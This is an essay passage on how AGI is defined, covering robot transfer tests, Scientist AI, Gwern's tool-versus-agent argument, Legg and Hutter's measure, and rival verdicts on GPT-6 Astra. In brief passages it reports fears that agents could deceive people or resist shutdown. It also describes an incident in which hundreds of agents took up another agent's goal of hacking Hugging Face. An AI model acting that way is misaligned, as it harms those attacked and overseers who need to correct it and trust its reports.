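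Other researchers leave fast control to separate software. In *VIA* (2026), a general-purpose agent with no robot-specific training clicks on a point in a camera image, and the software moves a robot's gripper there. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra direct a humanoid in a kitchen it hadn't seen before. Astra explored the room, later remembered which drawer held a person's medicine, and had the robot fetch it. But Astra chose from ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer, and by Moravec's reasoning those skills are the hard part.

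### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* rated robots on concrete tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI. Robots were already picking goods in warehouses with over 99% reliability. In homes, they could fold simple laundry and tidy a bedroom well enough for trials, but nobody had shown one cleaning a whole kitchen, and cooking a simple meal was at an early research stage. The main obstacle was transfer to new objects and places. Most demonstrations used robots trained for one task in one setting, and even Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on a set of hard household challenges. But Benjie Holson, who had designed the challenges to be beyond the robots of the day, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch.

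Transfer has improved since. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that tried to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, although its developers had collected no demonstrations of the task. It did part of the job alone and performed much better when a person talked it through each step. In one early experiment, success rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent half an hour improving their instructions, BusinessGhana reports. So the robot could already make the movements but lacked good instructions, which a language model might provide.

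In the largest test in unfamiliar homes, the humanoid robot company Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots tidy the living room, make the bed and fold towels. Figure had not collected data in those homes beforehand. The scoring was strict, according to 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology) in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes to test its robots on housework, one by one"). For example, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and it failed if a person stepped in even once for safety. Figure's new model, Helix 2.5, succeeded 56% of the time.

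A second model with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but without Helix 2.5's earlier training on a huge collection of recorded human behaviour, succeeded only 9% of the time. This suggests that Moravec's paradox is partly due to a shortage of data, since the internet is full of text but has few records of how people move and handle things. It also supports the idea that learning from human behaviour makes a machine more general, though the behaviour here is physical. But Helix 2.5 had been trained on all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. If its failures on the chores were independent, it would complete all three in only about one home in six.

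People still help robots do their jobs. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that one of Physical Intelligence's models ran a robot at a laundry without help 92% of the time, which leaves about five minutes in every hour for a person to cover.

### What happens to the four readings if physical work counts

If AGI has to include everything people can do, it has to include what they do at a computer. But defining AGI as the ability to do what people do at a computer is too narrow, because the definition would apply to a machine that couldn't do the work of a cook or a nurse. Dropping the words "at a computer" would remove what made the definition attractive to engineers.

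Training agents on computer work could still be a route to AGI, but evidence from robotics only partly supports this. General models trained for computer work can already help plan what a robot should do. But the recent gains in handling objects came from recordings of people and robots moving, not from practice with software. An AGI developer would probably need both kinds of training.

An agent could do all the world's office work without being able to fold a shirt, so sufficiency, the claim that solving delegated tasks in full would bring everything else with it, seems to fail. But people can also control robots from a computer. Physical Intelligence asked expert operators to fold shirts by remote control with a large industrial robot they hadn't used for this before, and the company's model π0.7 matched their success rate, which The Decoder gives as 80%. If "whatever a person can do at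 a computer" includes operating a robot, an agent that met the standard could do any physical job a skilled operator could do remotely. It would need to react as quickly as the operator, which computer-use agents can't yet do.

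## Must a general intelligence act, and must it act like a person?

Requirement is the claim that a system is AGI only if it can do whatever a person can do at a computer. On this view, a general intelligence must act, not only answer questions, and it must act roughly as people do, on their tasks and with their tools. Each condition needs its own defence, because a machine could fail either one and still seem intelligent.

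### Systems that only answer

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that chatbots had already achieved AGI. They pointed to the range of topics, tasks, languages and media the models could handle, and to the models' ability to take on new tasks from instructions alone. They did not list operating a computer. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but general-purpose. If they were right, AGI existed before agents were sold commercially, and a general intelligence does not have to be an agent. But they counted breadth and required little competence, and someone who can talk about law, accounting and chip design may be unable to do the work in any of those fields.

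Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued more broadly in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals came from an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed looking instead at the services AI systems provide to people. For example, if a firm needed contracts translated from a language that no existing service covered, it would ask a development service, which would gather texts, then train, test and deliver a translator. Drexler called this model comprehensive AI services. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to the "general" in AGI.

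This collection of services resembles the thousands of special-purpose machines that worried Nilsson, except that it can add to itself. No single service is generally intelligent, but given time the collection could do any job it was asked to do. Drexler's later update, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

Somebody still has to decide which service to call next. If a program chooses each call after looking at the last result, and continues until the job is done, the whole system is an agent. Drexler can accept this, because in his scheme agents are one kind of product developers can make. The EA Forum quotes him as saying they are this "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress". He denies only that the underlying technology has to be an agent.

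*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed design for an AI that doesn't act, called Scientist AI. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If the owner of the small firm asked why her invoices didn't match the bank statement, it might give a 90% probability that someone had swapped two digits and an 8% probability that a customer had underpaid. She would then decide what to change. Bengio and his colleagues propose this design for safety, because they fear that very capable agents could deceive people or resist being shut down.

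Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, which can vary separately. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but, they say, has no affordances. In fact, most people with the syndrome can still move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking. But nobody would think Bauby less intelligent if he had lost the ability to blink, so his case is a good counterexample to the claim that a general intelligence must be able to act. It doesn't refute the claim that a mind needs to act to learn, since Bauby had led an active life for 43 years before his stroke.

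Agency can also exist without much intelligence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the examples of bacteria and the Venus flytrap, whose behaviour serves biological objectives although neither can reason.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

A system that learns from human writing may pick up human goals along with knowledge. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to prevent this. First, the training data would distinguish facts from statements about them, so that an email saying "we have paid" would become "the customer wrote on 3 April that they had paid". Second, training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A forecast that a supplier will go bankrupt can come true by frightening off its customers, and a system rewarded for such successes might learn to cause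 the outcomes it predicts.

The paper proves that under certain assumptions this sort of training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. But it lists only the requirements for relabelling the data, without a finished algorithm. Its argument that the predictor would also be accurate depends on further assumptions. Scientist AI is therefore not yet an example of a general intelligence that doesn't act.

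If someone did build a very good predictor, they could easily turn it into an agent. Let $Q(G \mid h, a)$ be the predictor's probability that goal $G$ will come about if someone takes action $a$ after history $h$. A short program could then choose

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \, Q(G \mid h_t, a)$$

which is the action most likely to achieve the goal, carry it out, add the result to the history and ask again. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that people could misuse Scientist AI in this way. In the 2026 design, separate code supplies whatever agency the system needs, and the predictor checks proposed outputs for harm. If withholding an answer left a 1% chance of some harm and releasing it made this 5%, the odds would be about five times higher, and the code could withhold it. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit where Bengio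 directs research, agentic extensions of the predictor are already a subject of its research.

If a few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent, the predictor must already have nearly all of the agent's intelligence. Current models don't quite work this way. When DeepMind connected Gemini to the controls of video games, it could barely play until it had trained on recordings of people playing. But a predictor good enough to become an agent with so little code would know how likely each key press was to work. Part of what Gemini lacked was this kind of knowledge, and a developer could have discovered the gap by asking it questions.

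### Gwern's reply

The writer Gwern Branwen argued against earlier proposals of this kind in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. Gwern uses "tool" for an AI that only computes and advises, like a map program that suggests a route. Gwern argues that agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tools, but some of the essay's premises are much stronger than others.

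The economic premise is that people want results more than advice. They would rather be at their destination than know the best way to drive there. Keeping a person involved also limits speed. If a person's checking takes a share $p$ of a job's time, even an infinitely fast AI can't speed the job up by more than a factor of $1/p$, which is two if checking takes half the time. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. Grandmasters originally chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games. This premise looks right, and it helps explain why the leading companies are building agents. But a slower or less profitable system could still be generally intelligent.

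Gwern's shortest argument about intelligence is that an agent can always behave like a tool by doing nothing except answer questions. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool:

$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi)$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is how well a system $\pi$ performs, $T$ is the set of tools, and $A$ is the larger set of agents, which includes the tools. The inequality is true, but it compares the best possible systems, not the ones developers can train. Gwern acknowledges that it assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. Learning to act can also make a system worse at other tasks, as SIMA 2's lower scores in coding, mathematics and science showed.

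A more substantial premise is that an AI learns faster if it can choose its own data. Suppose a customer's software automatically pays every invoice below some limit between £0 and £1,024, and an AI has to find the limit to the nearest pound. If the AI can choose the invoice amounts, it can try £512, then £256 or £768, and keep halving the range until it finds the limit after ten invoices. If the amounts are random, it will typically need well over a thousand invoices.

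That enormous advantage comes from choosing the tests, which a system can do without carrying them out. A Scientist AI could recommend an invoice for £512, wait for the owner to report what happened, and then recommend the next amount. It would need the same ten invoices. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a system that only makes probabilistic predictions can still design scientific experiments. The Scientist AI would lose time if the owner took a day over each invoice, but the economic premise already covers that delay.

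For some kinds of learning, though, the lost time would be prohibitive. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, then became superhuman by playing against itself. No person could have played all those games on its behalf. AlphaGo could play them inside a computer, without acting on the outside world, because Go has exact rules. Few subjects have rules as exact. An AI learning how thousands of customers respond to changing prices, for example, has a real advantage if it can set the prices itself instead of asking someone to do it.

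Gwern also counts many operations inside a neural network as actions ("It's actions all the way down"). Attention selects the most relevant parts of an input, some networks control how long they compute, and some training methods select the next training examples. If all this counts as acting, a general intelligence very probably does have to act. But every chatbot already acts in this sense, since the Transformer is built around attention. So would Scientist AI, because one of its components proposes intermediate statements for the predictor to use before it answers. The premise that a general intelligence must act then gives no particular reason to build an agent that uses a browser.

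Gwern's arguments therefore support Method better than Requirement. They make it likely that developers will get further and sooner with systems that can act. But they support only a weaker version of Requirement, that a general intelligence must be able to work out what is worth doing or finding out. An AI could meet that condition by telling a person where to click, much as language models directed people's hands in the coffee tests.

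### The comparison with flight

Even if a general intelligence has to act, it may not have to act like a person. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in "Turing Test Considered Harmful" (1995) that imitating people was a bad goal for AI, and later developed the comparison with flight that Russell and Norvig also make. A competition to build a machine that birds would mistake for a bird would have done little for aviation. Aeroplanes fly faster and farther than birds, although they can't land on a branch.

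The comparison slightly oversimplifies the history. The Wright brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, but they also benefited from copying one feature of birds, although copying the whole bird had not helped. They got an idea for controlling their aircraft from the way soaring birds twist their wingtips.

A bigger difficulty is that there is no agreement on what general intelligence is, and people are the only undisputed example of it. Everyone could agree on what flying was without mentioning birds, so a machine with fixed wings obviously counted. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) argues that even the concept of an agent is too human-centred, and suggests that AGI may instead emerge from self-organising systems. Its main evidence is that criticism of the concept has become more influential in the research literature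 than the concept itself, which shows what researchers are discussing but not what sort of system will work.

### A definition that doesn't mention people

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence as independently of people as we define flight independently of birds. They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

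$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which may be any system that receives information and produces outputs.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, that sends the agent observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
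- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Suppose there were only three, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward of 1 in the most complex environment but only 0.1 in each of the others would score

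$$\frac{0.1}{8} + \frac{0.1}{32} + \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.017$$

An agent that earned 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 would score about 0.119, seven times the specialist's score, although the specialist did ten times better in the hardest environment. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one.

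The weights are meant to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, after 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. A more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and predicts 58, but we would think it odd to bet on 58.

Legg and Hutter's definition requires action, but the action can be as simple as a guess. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and receives a reward if it is right. A system that only answered questions could therefore be an agent by their definition, and it could score well, at least in environments that reward good answers.

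Legg and Hutter's definition also doesn't require the agent to resemble a person, or to have language, a body or a screen. They aren't sure how well people would score on it, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might compare well with us. Leaving people out of the definition makes it admirably impartial, but it also means that someone who wants a machine that can do what people do can't assume that a high-scoring one will.

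The weights have problems too. No program can calculate $K$ for every environment, so the measure can't be used directly as a test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates it by testing agents on a random sample of programs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

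The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. If describing an environment takes 20 more bits in one language than in another, its weight is about a million times smaller in the first. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable choice of language can make almost any agent look either very intelligent or very stupid. A natural choice would be a language that gives short descriptions to the environments people care about, but then the definition of intelligence would depend partly on human interests.

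### What likeness is good for

People designed offices, software and contracts for one another. This is a reason for an agent to use the same interfaces as people, but not a reason for it to behave like them. An agent also has to understand people well enough to know what they mean, which is different from resembling them. Bengio's predictor, for example, is meant to explain why people deceive each other without deceiving anyone itself.

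The best argument for making agents act like people is that people find it easier to check and correct work they recognise. A bookkeeper can follow another bookkeeper's steps and notice an unusual one. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in ten thousand times. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be very strong, and a human supervisor might have "corrected" it. This shows both that unfamiliar behaviour is hard to supervise and that insisting on familiar behaviour can make a system worse.

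Familiar behaviour can also reassure people when it shouldn't. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system trained to imitate people will copy their deceptiveness and desire to preserve themselves, along with their skills. It could give an ordinary-sounding but false explanation of what it had done.

In "The Turing Trap" (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson raises a different objection to human-like AI. He argues that a machine that does what a worker already does can replace the worker, who then loses bargaining power, while a machine that does something new can make the worker more valuable. If the ancient Greeks had automated all the work of their time, he says, they would have had leisure and plenty of pottery but no vaccines. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from new things. He thinks engineers, businesses and governments have too much incentive to replace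 people and too little to help them do more.

This is a reason to think carefully about which machines to build, but it doesn't bear on whether a machine is generally intelligent. It is also about matching what people achieve rather than how they behave, since a program could replace an accountant even if it did the accounts in a way no accountant would recognise.

### Two results in mathematics

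OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026). The manuscripts OpenAI released contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems, about 9%, according to Retraction Watch's "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts" (October 2026).

The user posed problems and the model returned answers. The model may have run calculations as it worked, but it didn't need to change anything outside the computer, and for most problems nobody guided it along the way. This is strong evidence that an AI can do very difficult intellectual work without acting on the world. But mathematics is unusually favourable to a system that only answers, because the statement of a problem normally contains everything needed to solve it. In other work, a system may have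 to gather the missing information itself, for example by asking a customer why they have stopped ordering.

The results resembled human work because they were papers written for mathematicians, but no mathematician works through thousands of problems at once. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026). When such a check succeeds, people can trust a proof without recognising its reasoning, but they still need to follow the argument to learn from it.

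The other case seems to favor agents more. About 10,000 of them found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). That is about a century of continuous work for a single agent. The case shows that acting, meaning trying something, seeing the result and trying again, can contribute to a great discovery, but not that the discovery required agents. To test that, OpenAI would have had to give the same problem and computing power to a model that only answers.

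No human research community could put 10,000 members to work on one problem without a break for 88 hours, as the agents did. Their resemblance to such a community in numbers therefore lends at most limited support to the view at Amazon's former lab that general intelligence emerges from social interaction. It is also unclear how much of the solution the agents found for themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

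### Does AGI need goals of its own?

In both cases, people chose the problems. Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, think a true agent would need more independence than this. They call today's systems "agentic" because their competence comes from workflows that engineers built around a model, including the instructions that set its goals. An "agentive" system would have its own goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They argue that only such a system could operate with real autonomy in the open world.

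Their proposed design would break large goals into smaller ones, test its plans in a separate world model and control its own reasoning. It would also develop its identity and treat learning as "continuous and endogenous" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Deng summarised the work by writing that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves".

Part of this is surely right. An agent that completes a long task has to set many smaller goals that nobody mentioned, and one that runs a shop has to keep paying the rent without a reminder. But both are ways of pursuing a goal, wherever that goal came from. Whether the goal is stored in the agent's weights or in a file that the harness loads each morning matters only if one works better than the other.

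Where a goal comes from seems even less important. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. The goal came from another AI agent, not a person, which makes the incident alarming but doesn't make the agents that adopted the goal any more intelligent. People don't choose all their goals either. Hunger comes from evolution, and employers decide most of what we do at work.

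Medical evidence suggests that intelligence can survive the loss of self-generated goals. After damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, some people sit for hours doing nothing and later say that their minds were empty. They can still do tasks when asked, and some score normally on intelligence tests. The neurologists Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois call this auto-activation deficit. These people had goals when they acquired their abilities, so their condition doesn't show that a person could become intelligent without goals.

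*Artificial Id* (2026) also suggests that drives and general reasoning are separable. In its software experiment, something like a drive arose in a simple adaptive system that had no general reasoning and no specific task to optimise. The paper proposes connecting such a drive to a general-purpose reasoner but doesn't test the combination, so it doesn't show that the reasoner would become more capable.

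Legg and Hutter don't require an agent to have goals of its own. In their formula, the environment determines what earns a reward, and an intelligent agent discovers what that is and does it well. By that standard, an excellent employee would be no less intelligent for only ever working on other people's projects.

An AI with its own goals could decide what to do when nobody had asked for anything. That might be necessary for an artificial scientist that chose its own questions, or for a machine that people wanted to treat as a person. Most people who delegate work want an agent to keep track of their goals instead. The owner of a small firm who had an agent correct a spreadsheet in March would like it to notice in April that the spreadsheet was wrong again and ask whether to correct it. To do that, the agent would have to remember what she wanted in March and recognise that she probably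 still wanted it.

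## Do other definitions of AGI give the same verdict on the same system?

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case for Definition, the claim that AGI is a system that can do whatever a person can do at a computer. OpenAI has since released newer models, but Astra set off a public argument about whether AGI had arrived, and people on each side judged it by different definitions.

### The dispute of September 2026

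At the launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the word no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reads "AGI era" as a claim about history, like dating the smartphone era from a phone that lacked most of today's features. Brockman spoke more directly in an interview recorded before the launch, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

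According to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”* ("OpenAI's president: Astra is the first model trained on 100,000 GPUs"), Brockman said more vaguely in the same interview that the previous model, Astra or the next one would pass most people's threshold for AGI. He thought Astra's main advance was its ability to use almost any program through the screen. That is close to Definition, although he didn't define AGI himself.

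Brockman's colleagues gave different answers. About a week earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company wasn't quite at AGI but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI. All three presumably knew much the same facts about Astra, so they were probably using different standards. 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?") that Altman had also called AGI an extremely ill-defined term.

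Under an early agreement, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, but the contract didn't define AGI. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger, a profit of around $100 billion. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects to using profit in this way, because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the triggers with fixed dates, so neither company's rights now depend on what counts as AGI.

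Three days after Astra's launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Huang had made the same claim in March about earlier agents, and that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Nobody can check the claim without a definition of AGI, though Huang's commercial interest doesn't make it false.

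The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). But he expected it to do best on tasks where a program can verify the answer and to have many problems with open-ended ones. He also wanted to know whether it could do any of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film, which most adults can do, to writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Almost nobody could do eight, so the test sets a much higher standard than matching one person.

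A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's. It pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition of AGI, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for it. It also warned against crediting one system with what another has done. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem may well be the kind of discovery Marcus and Brundage had in mind, but it came from an internal model more capable than Astra. OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and verify the proof.

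### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying how test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. They test ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, and a system with 100 points is AGI. They don't count physical skills or the specialist knowledge that people are paid for at work.

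| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
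| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a conversation yesterday was about | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find a way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The totals depend on how the abilities are weighted. Speed counts as much as reasoning, and GPT-5 lost seven points for being slow at, or unable to do, tasks with images, sounds and a mouse. Ten of the 30 points by which it beat GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing because it couldn't process images or sound. If long-term memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 44. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other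 weights would be reasonable.

Adding the scores also makes a complete failure look small. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would get 90, but it would forget each day's work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which suggests multiplying the scores instead of adding them. One way to do this is the geometric mean:

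$$M = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_{10})^{1/10}$$

where $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$, out of ten. With nine tens and a zero, $M$ is 0. But if the system earned a single point for memory, $M$ would jump to $10^{0.9} \approx 7.9$, or 79%, which seems far too large a change for such a small improvement. No formula really solves this problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

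They tested GPT-4 and GPT-5, but not Astra. Astra's most famous results would hardly affect its total. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Astra's success at research-level problems couldn't raise that score. GPT-5 lost only three points in reasoning, on tasks that involve inferring rules from examples and from feedback. Astra needed much the same skills to get 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions, so that result might be worth about three points. If Astra still scored zero for memory storage, it could get 90 at most, and wouldn't be AGI by this definition.

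But an agent built on Astra might not score zero. One of the tests asks what topic came up in a conversation yesterday, and an agent that had saved notes could look up the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. They would prefer a memory that continually adjusts the model's weights. But an examiner who sees only correct answers can't tell which kind of memory produced them. The agent could earn points for memory if notes are allowed. Ruling them out would make the definition depend on how a system works as well as on what it can do.

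### Human baselines and profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out a similar framework at Google DeepMind but don't calculate a total. Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text, movement and control of a computer
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
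- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

They propose giving the same tests, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. An AI that did better than 700 out of 1,000 people on the learning tests would be at the 70th percentile for learning. The ten percentiles make up its profile. They also propose keeping the tests private, so that developers can't train on them, and having outsiders check the results.

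The paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Huxiu reports that DeepMind has offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. According to the same article, DeepMind thinks that current models beat most people at mathematics and factual recall, but do worse than most at learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and understanding social situations. That view predates Astra and is a general impression rather than a measured profile.

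One of the hypothetical profiles is a system above the human median in all ten faculties. Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in $2^{10} = 1024$ would. In fact, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the proportion would be one in eleven. So a machine could have much more even abilities than a typical person before anyone agreed to call it human-level.

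Burnell and colleagues would probably let an agent use its notes. They measure what a system can do, not how it does it, and they recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit the odd consequence that the same model then seems more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Their DeepMind framework looks similar to the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, but the two could give opposite verdicts on an agent whose memory was a set of files.

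### Levels of AGI and Minimal AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a paper by DeepMind researchers, had already proposed a scale that rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. A system with a wide range is "emerging" AGI if it does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and "competent" if it reaches at least the median of skilled adults on most mental tasks. The higher levels are "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "emerging" and thought that "competent" came closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

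Astra is at least "emerging", and whether it is "competent" depends on the tasks. An earlier OpenAI model matched or beat professionals in most GDPval comparisons. But Astra failed more than half of the office workflows in AutomationBench, and its successor fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability, on a scale from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works independently. If a firm made Astra ask permission before every purchase, Astra would have less autonomy but the same ability. OpenAI's charter combines autonomy and ability in its definition by requiring AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a decision about supervision could affect whether a system counts.

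Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote both its frameworks, also uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. It wouldn't have to match exceptional people such as Einstein. On 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (November 2026). So he doesn't seem to think Astra already qualifies, even by this fairly modest standard.

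### The verdicts side by side

| Definition or test | What counts | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adept: whatever a person can do at a computer | Computer tasks of any kind | Not yet, judging by its failures at office work | Getting better at a job over months |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming people at most valuable work | Economic results and autonomy | Undecided; OpenAI reported no GDPval result | Most paid occupations |
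| ARC Prize: acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a person | Efficiency of learning | ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is AGI | Learning in open-ended situations |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: generality | Range of topics and tasks | Yes, as for chatbots in 2023 | Little, since the standard is low |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult | Ten abilities, added up | No, if it still scores zero for memory storage | Its score for each ability |
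| Burnell and colleagues: human baselines | Percentiles in ten faculties | None | Its whole profile |
| *Levels of AGI* | Performance and range | At least "emerging" | Whether it is "competent" |
| Legg: Minimal AGI | Mental tasks people can typically do | Not yet, as Legg's forecast implies | No agreed test exists |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten difficult tasks | Not passed; at launch Marcus knew of no AI that had done any | Most of the ten tasks |

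Astra clearly qualifies as AGI only under the most lenient definition. It falls short of some of the others, and nobody has fully tested it against the rest, so a sceptic who says it has failed every serious test is also overstating the case.

### Finished work or underlying abilities?

The definitions in the table fall roughly into two groups, those about getting work done and those about mental abilities. This division goes back to the origin of the term. As Burnell and colleagues recount, Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Legg independently came up with the same name in 2001 for a book co-edited by Ben Goertzel, which emphasised self-understanding and learning to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built.

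People who prefer to test abilities can argue that finished work may hide a system's serious weaknesses if the system relied heavily on its harness or written notes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such help creates an illusion of generality. They say, for example, that a large context window is no substitute for long-term memory in tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

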